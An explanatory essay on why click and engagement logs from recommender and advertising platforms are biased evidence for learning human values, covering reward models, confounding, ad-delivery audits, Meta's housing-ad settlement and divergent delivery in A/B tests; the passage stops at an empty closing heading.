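# Learning human values from data shaped by recommendation and advertising systems

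## What can a click reveal when a system chose what the person saw?

Value learning is the attempt to infer, from people's behaviour or judgements, what an AI system should aim for. Developers need this evidence because nobody can write down in full what people want. Online platforms hold an enormous amount of it, in the form of clicks, votes, ratings, purchases and minutes watched. Each record shows a person responding to something, but in most cases an algorithm had already chosen what to show them because a model predicted a response.

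The algorithm is usually a recommender, a system that selects and orders items for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists their uses in social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and ad targeting. A recommender often works without a query, so users may see items they didn't ask for. Engagement means the responses that platforms record, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds to maximise session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell to advertisers.

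Advertising adds another party, the advertiser, who supplies an ad and describes an audience. The platform's delivery algorithm then decides which of the eligible people see the ad, typically through an auction. As Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, the winner depends on both money and how relevant the platform predicts the ad will be to the particular user. Each successful showing of an item to a person is an exposure, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of exposures. This rate measures how often people clicked on an ad after the platform chose them to see it, not how much people like the ad.

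### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers commonly turn human judgements into a training target through a reward model, which scores outputs by predicted human approval or response. They then use these scores to train another model, such as the one behind a chatbot. They usually train the reward model on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt x and two candidate answers, y and y′, and picks the better one.

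To get from picks to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%.

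When fitting the model, the developer knows the picks but not the scores, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A comparison adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the winning answer a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

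The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Nobody can therefore tell from the scores whether both answers were good or both were bad.

The scores also reflect anything that influenced people's picks, including instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. When people disagree, their conflicting judgements have to be combined into a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a hidden social welfare function, meaning an unstated rule for how much each person's preferences count.

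The same method can also use clicks. If two headlines appear side by side and a reader opens one, an engineer can record that headline as the winner. The calculation is the same whether the reader thought about the choice or tapped without thinking.

### A response, a preference and a value

A response is an event in which someone sees an item and clicks, lingers or scrolls past. A preference is a ranking of one option above another when the person could have either. Stray and colleagues borrow their definition of values from the design literature: "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The values that matter most for value learning are those a person would still endorse after thinking about them.

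Suppose a man opens a video of a motorway pile-up late at night. He would have chosen the last episode of a series he follows if the screen had also offered it, so his click doesn't reveal which of the two he prefers. If a friend asked him on Sunday morning how he wants his evenings to go, he would say he wants to be asleep by eleven. The log contains only the click, which is his response to what the system showed him. Stray and colleagues describe a similar tension over time, in which entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need while more informative content does more good in the long run.

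That gap between behaviour and values would exist even on a platform that didn't select what people saw. Selection makes the responses themselves hard to interpret, even before anyone tries to infer values from them.

### The responses nobody recorded

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is how a person would respond to a given item if the platform showed it, whether or not it ever did. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) borrows medical terms, calling watching a film the treatment and the viewer's rating the outcome. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) extends the idea to every pairing of a user with an item. A service with a million users and a million items therefore has a trillion potential outcomes, and its log contains only a small fraction of them.

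A user may not click on an item because it doesn't interest them or because they never knew it existed, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field. They object to engineers' common practice of recording missing clicks as zeros, which treats both cases as dislike.

The missing responses follow a pattern related to the responses themselves. If they were missing by chance, they would do limited harm. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a medical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. The death rate among aspirin takers could then be one and a half times the rate among everyone else. A doctor who saw only those rates and stopped prescribing aspirin would cause more patients to die. This is confounding, in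 which a common cause of the exposure and the response makes the association between them a misleading guide to the exposure's effect.

On a recommender, a user's taste is often the common cause of what they see and what they click. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) describe how a user's preferences shape past clicks, which in turn shape the recommendations. The same preferences also shape what the user does next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show a similar problem in chat feedback, using an imagined population of medical experts and lay users. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A developer who pooled everyone's votes could easily conclude that people in general like jargon.

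The notation also assumes, as *Causal Inference* explains, that a treatment comes in only one version and that one person's outcome does not depend on what others received. Both assumptions are questionable for feeds. A post at the top of the screen is hardly the same treatment as that post nine places down, because people notice and trust the first items more. A user who can see how thousands of others rated a film may move their own rating closer to theirs.

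### Two averages

The effect of selection is easiest to see in a pair of sums. Sort people into types, fine enough that within a type there is no remaining link between who sees an item and how they would respond to it. For an item m, the log gives the mean response among the people who saw it:

Σ P(type | shown m) × response(type, m)

The learner usually wants the mean response across a whole population:

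Σ P(type) × response(type, m)

The sign Σ means "add up over all types". The term response(type, m) is the average potential outcome for that type; for clicks, it is the fraction who would click on m if they saw it. P(type) is the type's share of the population, and P(type | shown m) is its share among those who saw m. The two sums differ only in their weights. Braun and Schwartz model advertising this way, with one mix of types for the advertiser's audience and another for the people who receive the ad.

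Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are anglers, and 40% of anglers would click on a fishing video if shown it, compared with 2% of other users. The platform shows the video to 100 people, 80 of them anglers. The expected click-through rate in the log is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2%, or 32.4%. Across all 1,000 users, it would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. The log contains no false data, but collecting ten times as many clicks in the same way would only make the 32.4% estimate more precise, without moving it toward 5.8%.

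The two averages agree if every type responds alike, because the weights then don't matter. They also agree if the people who saw m have the same mix of types as the population, and random assignment is the dependable way to achieve that. *Causal Inference* explains why with an example in which coin flips divide patients into two groups and the staff then treat the wrong group. The expected result is the same, because only chance separated the groups.

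The log's average minus the population's average exactly equals the covariance, across people, between the chance of seeing m and the response to m, divided by the overall share of people who saw it. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A platform makes it positive on purpose when it shows items to the people most likely to respond, so the log will tend to overstate how the wider population would respond, and better targeting increases the overstatement.

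An advertiser who only wants to forecast next week's clicks, from the same platform and the same algorithm, should use the average from the log, not the population's average. Braun and Schwartz make the general point that whether such selection is a problem depends on why someone ran the test. A learner who wants to know what people are like needs the population's average, and must first choose the population, whether that is the platform's users, a country's adults, or some wider group. Statistical methods can't settle that choice, but reweighting the log can sometimes recover the population's average when the chance of exposure is known.

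### Who did the selecting

On an advertising platform, several parties narrow the data before anyone analyses it. One is the advertiser, who chooses whom to target. Braun and Schwartz imagine a landscaper in Houston who asks to reach high-income homeowners over thirty within fifty miles. The landscaper wrote this targeting rule and so knows it, and it may well describe exactly the population the landscaper cares about.

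Within that audience, the platform chooses which users see an ad, and this choice causes most of the confounding in ad data. It might favour users who comment on nature photographs over users who post in craft groups. The criteria are proprietary, so the landscaper cannot see them, and the platform reports results only as totals or for broad groups such as age and gender.

After the system chooses what to show, the user decides what to open, and how to treat that decision depends on what the learner wants to know. For star ratings, it is another filter on which items get rated. Chen and colleagues report a survey that compared people's ratings of randomly chosen items with their ratings of items they had picked themselves. People tended to rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate particularly good or particularly bad items. But Chaney and colleagues argue that when the data record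 what people chose to view, as clicks do, that choice is what the learner should predict, and correcting for it would discard the signal. The learner needs to separate out the platform's part in the choice instead.

### Four problems that selection causes

A learner that treats a platform's log as a record of what people want makes several kinds of error, and correcting one kind can leave the others in place.

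The people who see an item differ from the people who don't. Suppose a bakery posts about its sourdough classes, and the platform shows the post to people who already bake. Their delight leads the owner to conclude, wrongly, that the town wants to learn about sourdough. Most of the town never saw the post and would have scrolled past it.

Some items never appear in a person's feed. If a teenager's feed is full of football and has never included a string quartet, the log contains no evidence of whether the teenager likes or dislikes chamber music, and another year of football clips won't add any.

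A recommendation system is in a feedback loop when it learns from behaviour that its own recommendations shaped. For example, a music app puts a song at the top of a morning playlist, and commuters let it play because their phones are in their pockets. At the next update, the app counts those plays as evidence that people like the song, so it keeps the song at the top and even more commuters let it play.

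Exposure also changes the person. Suppose a recommender shows a run of chess clips to someone with no interest in chess, who then learns a few openings and joins a club by spring. The record of this person's taste may be accurate throughout, unlike the commuters' record, which was wrong about a taste that never changed. Both the early indifference and the later enthusiasm may be real, so a learner trying to work out what this person values could correctly infer either one, and the recommender helped produce the enthusiasm.

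## How do advertising platforms decide who sees an ad, and what have audits found?

Outsiders can measure part of how a platform chooses who sees an ad, because anyone can buy an ad and read the platform's report on who saw it. Researchers have done this mostly on Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. They target an ad at an audience with roughly equal numbers of, say, men and women, and check who receives it. The recipients are often mostly men or mostly women, and finding out why has been the harder part of the research.

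### One auction

An advertiser on Facebook supplies a picture, some text and a link, sets a budget, and describes an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The advertiser also picks an objective. Under "reach", Meta tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. Under "conversions", it looks for people who are likely to take a further step, such as filling in a job application. Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, within the budget, so advertisers generally don't name a price for each person.

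When a user opens the app and there is room for an ad, Meta runs an auction among all the ads whose audiences include that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is its estimate of how good the ad's content is. The ad with the highest total value wins. Meta's machine-learning systems control all three inputs, including the bid, and the advertiser sees none of them.

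Suppose a sawmill targets a job ad at every adult in a town and bids $2 per click. Meta predicts a 1% chance that Dan will click and a 0.6% chance that Ruth will, and gives the ad a quality score of 0.002. The ad's total value is 2 × 0.01 + 0.002, or 0.022, for Dan, and 0.014 for Ruth. If the best competing ad scores 0.018 for each of them, Dan sees the sawmill's ad and Ruth doesn't. If Meta makes similar predictions for the town's other men and women, almost everyone who sees the ad will be a man, even though the women's predicted click rate is more than half the men's. Each auction has a single winner, so a moderate gap in predictions can produce a near-total gap in exposure.

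Even when Meta's predictions are the same for men and women, the sawmill's ad can still reach mostly men because another business bids more to reach women. Suppose Meta predicts that Dan and Ruth each have a 1% chance of clicking, so the sawmill's ad scores 0.022 for both. If a clothing shop that wants female customers bids enough to score 0.030 for Ruth, she sees the shop's ad instead.

In both cases, the sawmill asked the platform to show its ad to everyone. The audience could also have skewed toward men because more men were online that day, or because the sawmill chose an objective that men are more likely to fulfil. An auditor who finds a skewed audience has to separate these possible causes.

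### The same audience, a different picture

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of an ad's content on who saw it by running ads in sets. The ads in a set ran at the same time, to the same audience, with the same budget, and differed only in their content and the page they linked to. Every ad in a set therefore faced the same competition, even if other advertisers were paying more to reach women that day. If two ads then reached different mixes of people, the cause had to be how the platform or its users responded to the content.

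Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers estimated race from location. They uploaded names from North Carolina's public voter records, taking white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another. They then used Facebook's report on where people saw the ad to estimate how many viewers were white and how many were Black.

In one audit, researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, for 24 hours. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier job ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver job ads was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads varied less, and only by race. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses for sale.

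Two further experiments make it unlikely that those gaps began with users' reactions, such as the first few men clicking on the lumber ad and the first few women scrolling past it. The system could have learned from such reactions within minutes. In one experiment, the researchers ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics, then swapped the pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

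The other experiment used five pictures of stereotypical interest to men, five of stereotypical interest to women, and a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares to users, but the files still contained the image data. All the ads had the same text, headline and link. When the ads targeted every adult user in the United States, those with "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with "female" pictures. The split was the same for the invisible copies as for the visible originals. Users couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have been using the image data to decide who was shown each ad.

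This is the strongest evidence in the audits that a platform predicts who will want an ad before anyone has reacted to it. Facebook tracks ad performance to make such predictions, so they were most likely based on how earlier users had responded to earlier ads. A woman's chance of seeing the lumber ad may therefore have depended on how other women had responded to other ads.

The experiments can't show whether the predictions were right. In another set, the audience for an ad listing the year's top country albums was 80% white, while the audience for one listing hip-hop albums was 13% white. Ali and colleagues accept that the relevance system could be working as intended, if tastes in music differ that much. They also limit their findings to the ads they ran, since other lumber companies' ads might reach a different mix of people.

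### Jobs that need the same skills

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tests whether platforms skew the delivery of job ads by gender for reasons other than qualifications. US employment law lets advertisers favour qualified people, so a platform accused of hiding lumber jobs from women could argue that fewer women are qualified. To rule out this explanation, the researchers advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements, one at a company with a mostly male workforce and the other at a company with far more women.

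One pair of ads was for delivery drivers. At the pizza chain Domino's, 98% of drivers were men, while more than half the drivers for Instacart, which delivers groceries, were women. Anyone who can deliver pizza can deliver groceries, so a system that went only by qualifications should have shown both ads to about the same share of women. The other two pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.

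The auditors didn't know how many of the people online at the time were women. They didn't need to, because the two ads in a pair drew on the same people. They compared the share of women among those who saw the first ad, s₁, with the share among those who saw the second, s₂:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s is the share of women in the two ads' combined audience, and n₁ and n₂ are each ad's impressions, the number of times it appeared on someone's screen. If the platform treated the two ads alike, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

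The auditors ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. All nine Facebook runs showed a significant gap in the same direction as the gender gap in the existing workforce, with more men seeing the Domino's ad and more women seeing the Netflix ad. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant gap, and it barely crossed the threshold. If a platform had no gap, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 37% of the time, so this run is weak evidence of a gap on LinkedIn.

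The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of unskewed delivery than it looks, though. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the auditors inferred it from the county, and LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers. In one run, they could infer the sex behind 474 impressions of the Domino's ad and 426 of the Instacart ad. Women accounted for 49% of the first and 54% of the second, a difference with a Z of about 1.6. With samples that size, a gap would have to reach about six and a half percentage points to be statistically significant, so the audit could have missed a modest skew.

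The auditors also checked how much of the Facebook gaps came from the advertiser's objective. Their first ads had asked for conversions, so the gaps could have arisen because Facebook was looking for likely applicants, as requested. When the auditors asked for reach instead, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for every pair, so the platform was responsible for the remaining skew.

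Imana and colleagues came closer than earlier auditors to showing unlawful discrimination because they held qualifications constant, but they didn't hold interest constant. A woman qualified for either driving job might still prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. Facebook's system may have picked up a real difference in preferences, or only the pattern of who already worked at each company. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to learn people's preferences from the clicks, even if it may not matter to a court.

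### The price of reaching women

In the sawmill example, a clothing shop's bid kept Ruth from seeing the job ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, argue that competing bids similarly kept some women from seeing a real careers ad. They ran a plain ad, "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), on Facebook in 191 countries, open to all adults. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million, and the gap was widest among people in their prime career years.

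Neither predicted interest nor a shortage of women on Facebook seems to explain why the ad reached fewer women than men. Women who saw it clicked more often than men did, at an average of 0.167% against 0.131%, and women were the more active Facebook users. The researchers also tested whether the system had learned local prejudice against women, using World Bank data on women's schooling, employment and legal equality. The share of women among people who saw the ad was no lower in countries that scored badly on these measures.

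Facebook gave advertisers a suggested bid for each group, which averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men, when the overall average was 45 cents. The difference was largest for women between 25 and 44. Lambrecht and Tucker found a possible reason in data from an online retailer, where women who clicked an ad were more likely than men to put something in the shopping cart. Retailers will pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so a careers website that sets the same maximum bid for everyone loses more of the auctions for women and spends more of its money on men. The careers website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, which fits this account because it never won the auctions that would have cost more.

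Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for the price explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they couldn't observe the auctions. The click rates are also hard to interpret because they come only from the women Facebook chose to show the ad to. If Facebook chose women more selectively than men, the women who saw the ad would have clicked more often even if women in general were less interested.

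Ali and colleagues tested the role of money more directly by running identical ads to identical audiences and changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached by the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% of those reached by the most expensive. The budget must therefore have caused the shift, which is hard to explain unless women cost more to reach.

Price and prediction can also jointly affect who sees an ad. When Lambrecht and Tucker repeated their test on Instagram, which Meta also owns, only about one impression in seven went to a woman. Clicks from women cost almost twice as much, but this time men were also more likely to click, so the study doesn't show how much each factor contributed. On Google's display network and on Twitter, men again received more impressions than women.

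Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, each with enough funding, but Facebook rejected the ad. Its anti-discrimination rules didn't allow job ads that excluded either sex, even for this purpose.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to choose who received housing ads. The two sides filed a settlement the same day. The penalty was $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In the agreement, Meta denied liability and any wrongdoing.

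The larger consequence was a change to the auction. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, which would bring the people who saw a housing ad closer in sex and race to the people eligible to see it. "Variance" here isn't the statistician's variance. For sex, the settlement defines it like this:

variance = ½ × ( |eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women| )

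The delivered share is the group's portion of the ad's impressions. To calculate the eligible share, Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad in the past 30 days, then works out the group's portion of all the ad impressions those people received. Heavy Facebook users therefore count for more than light ones. For race, the sum runs over four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other), and Meta estimates each user's race from their surname and postcode.

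If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and an ad goes to 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. This means one impression in ten would have to move from women to men to close the gap. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression changes both shares. With the same eligible shares, an ad that went to 90% men, like the lumber ads, would have a variance of 0.4.

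Once an ad is running, the VRS measures its variance from time to time and adjusts the bid. The system receives a numerical summary of each potential viewer that leaves out race and sex, and predicts whether a higher or a lower bid would reduce the variance. For example, the sawmill's ad scored 0.014 for Ruth, against a competitor's 0.018. If the VRS multiplied the sawmill's bid by 1.5, its ad would score 2 × 1.5 × 0.006 + 0.002, or 0.020, and Ruth would see it.

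In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed how often this had to succeed. The targets apply to the share of housing ads whose variance stays under a limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

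Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays and the government approved, checks the results every four months using figures that Meta supplies. According to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*, the settlement put Meta's system under court supervision through June 2026. Meta also voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System to ads for jobs and credit, and planned to add insurance and other financial products from early 2025.

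### Lower variance at a higher price

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the VRS in the 2025 evaluation that set out the auction formula. They ran two copies of each ad and declared one as housing, which switched the VRS on for that copy only. Meta's rules require real housing ads to be declared, so they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and a university.

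In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The variance by sex had less room to fall, since 15 of the 18 ads were already under 5% without the VRS. However, the auditors didn't have Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of their own VRS ads, which would naturally be close to their own average. The experiment does show that the VRS pulled very different ads toward a common mix of people, as it should if it works, but it doesn't show that Meta chose the right mix.

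The VRS made ad delivery more equal, but with it on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. The auditors made six comparisons by race or sex for an ad for the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad than before, so delivery became more equal partly because Meta showed the ad to fewer people overall.

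The settlement's targets count impressions rather than people. Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many impressions it gets. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta let the largest 19% of ads miss the 10% limit for race, 79% of all impressions would escape correction. They have no evidence that Meta does this, but the terms would permit it.

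The voluntary extension to job and credit ads appears to be weaker. The audience for the hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the VRS, 43–44% Black when the auditors declared the ad as housing, and 55–60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit ad.

As an alternative, they split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with the VRS, and at a lower cost per person. It's also easy to understand, unlike a hidden multiplier. American advertisers can't split housing, job or credit campaigns this way themselves, for the reason Lambrecht and Tucker encountered, but Meta could do it for them.

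### People the platform can't label

Advertisers can split a budget by sex only if the platform knows each user's sex, and many people use Google Search without logging in. Google labels users male, female or unknown. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. Separate campaigns for men and women would have excluded everyone labeled unknown. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public service has good reason to include them.

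Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown sex alone, so the researchers first ran one campaign for women and another for men plus unknown users, then switched to one for men and another for women plus unknown users. They did this for six weeks and compared the results with 31 weeks of the agency's ordinary campaigns.

In the ordinary campaign that aimed for clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions that went to people with a gender label. The single-sex campaigns lowered that share to 52.2%. The campaigns that included users of unknown gender lowered it only to 54.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. They were cheaper than the single-sex campaigns, but both cost more per impression than not splitting at all. On Meta, budget-splitting was cheaper than the VRS, but here it is compared with an ordinary campaign, so the two findings are consistent. The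 two periods fell in different seasons, which could account for some of the change.

Even in the single-sex campaigns, where spending was almost exactly equal, men still received more impressions. Women cost more to reach, so the same money bought fewer impressions among them. An advertiser who wants equal exposure has to keep adjusting the two budgets as prices change.

### What a click log inherits from the auction

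The audits confirm on real platforms what the previous section's weighted averages described in theory. Auditors can observe the weights, meaning how the mix of people who saw an ad differs from the mix the advertiser asked for. The weights can be very uneven even when the advertiser targets everyone, so a system that learns values from click logs isn't learning from a fair sample of the audience. Platforms steer ads in the same way when advertisers test one message against another. But the averages also depend on how each kind of person would respond, which no audit can observe for people who never saw the ad.

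A log tends to overstate the wider population's response when the platform picks likely clickers, but it can understate that response when price drives the selection. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, women cost more to reach than men and also clicked more. Pooled across all countries, the ad received 15.7 clicks per 10,000 impressions. If men and women had received equal numbers of impressions and clicked at the same rates as before, it would have received 15.9. The difference is tiny, but the estimate assumes that the women who missed the ad were like the women who saw it, which can't be checked with the study's data.

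Balancing the audience by sex or race doesn't remove the problem, because the VRS corrects the proportions between groups but leaves the platform free to choose people within them. Suppose Meta showed the sawmill's ad to 100 men and 100 women, with a variance of zero, but chose the women from those who follow forestry pages. Thirty of those women might click, even though only 3 in 100 of all the women in town would.

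Ruth might have wanted the sawmill job even if she never saw the ad. Her record wouldn't show whether Meta had predicted she wouldn't be interested or a clothing shop had outbid the sawmill.

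## Can a platform's A/B test show which message people prefer?

Advertisers also run pairs of ads, as the auditors in the previous section did, but more often to learn about people than about the platform. They use a free tool called an A/B test. The advertiser supplies two versions of an ad, the platform divides the audience at random, and the advertiser learns which version did better. This would be a fair comparison of the two messages if the platform showed each version to everyone in its half of the audience, or to a random sample of that half. Instead, platforms randomise who may see each ad, then let the delivery algorithm decide who does see it.

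### Eligible at random, shown by prediction

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta splits users into groups for an A/B test. Meta gives each test a random number, combines it with each user's ID, and scrambles the result with a mathematical function. The output places the user in group A or group B for the whole test. If ad A wins an auction for someone in group B, Meta withholds it and shows the next-best ad.

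The two groups are therefore alike, apart from chance differences. But many of their members never see the ad they are eligible for, because it has to win an auction for each of them. Within each group, the algorithm directs that group's ad toward people likely to respond to it.

Suppose the Houston landscaper from the first section wants to know whether to promote native-plant gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. In Braun and Schwartz's example, the ad about beauty goes disproportionately to people who post about crafts, and the ad about sustainability to people who comment on nature photographs. If the sustainability ad gets more clicks, its message may be better, or nature lovers may be more likely than the craft group to click on either ad.

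This is divergent delivery, in which a platform shows the ads in one test to different mixes of people because it optimises each ad separately. Unlike an unrepresentative audience, it makes the comparison unfair for every group. If both of the landscaper's ads went only to nature lovers, the test would fairly compare the messages for nature lovers, though not for Houston's homeowners in general.

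### What a holdout adds

Meta's other main tool, the Lift test, measures whether a campaign changes what people do. It randomly assigns some users to a control group, or holdout, that can't see the campaign. The auction runs as usual for these users, but if the advertiser's ad wins, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. The algorithm treats both groups the same, so any difference in their behaviour beyond chance must come from the campaign. If 5% of the test group and 4% of the control group buy a tent, the campaign's lift is one percentage point.

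That lift applies to the kind of people the algorithm selected, and it could be larger or smaller in the advertiser's whole audience. Braun and Schwartz describe a case in which the lift is smaller among the selected people, because the algorithm favours those who would probably have bought the product anyway and an ad can't do much to change their behaviour.

Meta's A/B test has no control group. It counts only the purchases or other results that Meta can link to someone seeing the ad, and it ranks the ads by cost per result. In an example from Burtch and colleagues, ad A costs $250 and leads to 20 purchases, while ad B costs $180 and leads to 30. Meta runs many simulations based on these figures and picks the ad that most often has the lower cost per purchase, which would probably be ad B, at $6 against $12.50. An ad can therefore win partly because its audience was cheap to reach. Women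 cost more to reach in Lambrecht and Tucker's data, so an ad that Meta showed mostly to women could lose even if the people who saw it responded just as well.

Meta lets advertisers run a Lift test on each ad and compare the two lifts, and it will name a winner. Braun and Schwartz argue that this does not solve both problems. Each lift comes from a different mix of people, so they argue that the difference between the lifts still combines the effect of the message with the effect of the audience.

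### Poets and Quants

Braun and Schwartz use an imaginary audience of Poets and Quants to show how badly this can go wrong. An advertiser tests a Words ad against a Numbers ad, and the Words ad is better for both groups. Its lift, which could be measured in extra sign-ups per thousand people shown the ad, is 12 among Poets and 31 among Quants. The Numbers ad has a lift of 8 among Poets and 29 among Quants.

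The algorithm doesn't show the two ads to the same mix, though. Quants make up 42% of the people who see Words and 74% of the people who see Numbers. The test therefore reports these lifts:

Words: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 = 19.98, or about 20

Numbers: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 = 23.54, or about 24

The advertiser concludes that Numbers is the better ad. In the full audience, which is 40% Quants, the lifts would have been:

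Words: 0.60 × 12 + 0.40 × 31 = 19.6

Numbers: 0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 29 = 16.4

Numbers wins the test because more of the people who see it are Quants, who respond better than Poets to either ad. If a is the share of Quants among people shown Words, and b is their share among people shown Numbers, then Words' lead in the test is:

4 + 19a − 21b

When a and b are equal, this simplifies to 4 − 2a, so Words wins by between 2 and 4 whatever the mix. With a at 42%, Numbers wins once b passes 57%, so a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two audiences is enough to reverse the result.

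This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The reversal requires a small difference between the ads, a large difference between the groups, and a weaker ad that reaches more of the people who tend to respond. Braun and Schwartz argue that testing can make this last condition more likely. In an ordinary campaign, an algorithm that predicted Numbers would do worse might stop showing it. During a test it has to keep showing Numbers to somebody, so it chooses Quants, who respond to that ad best.

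An advertiser who saw separate results for Poets and Quants would notice that Words won in both groups. But the platform's report doesn't break down results by the types its algorithm uses, so the advertiser can't tell whether a reversal has happened.

### Recruiting for the City of Detroit

Braun and Schwartz ran into the problem in the summer of 2018 while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. The city wanted to know which messages would attract applicants, and planned to use the results on posters and flyers as well as online. The researchers set up a Facebook test with holdouts, aimed at everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, excluding Canada.

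The researchers wrote 12 recruitment ads, one for every combination of three jobs (data analyst, patrol officer and domestic violence officer), two headlines (one about serving the community and one about advancing a career) and two styles of text (more rational or more emotional). They added two ads for local non-profit programmes, for a total of 14. Over three weeks, 96,150 people saw the ads, 50.2% of them women.

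Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. For the data analyst ads, the figure was 49.7%. The text made a smaller difference, with women making up 50.3% of the audience for the emotional version and 49.2% for the rational one. The two non-profit ads differed more. Women made up 57.0% of the people who saw the ad for a school attendance programme and 50.8% of those who saw the ad for a police athletics programme.

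These gaps are small compared with those in the audits of job ads, but they understate the difference in exposure because some people saw an ad many times. By the researchers' count, women received 58% of impressions for the domestic violence ads and 48% for the patrol ads, a gap about twice as large as when each person is counted once.

Even so, a gender imbalance this size is unlikely by itself to reverse a result unless men and women respond very differently. It would also be easy to correct, because Facebook reports results by gender and the researchers could have reweighted them. Braun and Schwartz were more concerned about the characteristics that Facebook uses but doesn't report. If the audiences differed in gender, they probably differed in those too, and nobody outside the company could measure by how much.

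### What Meta found in its own tests

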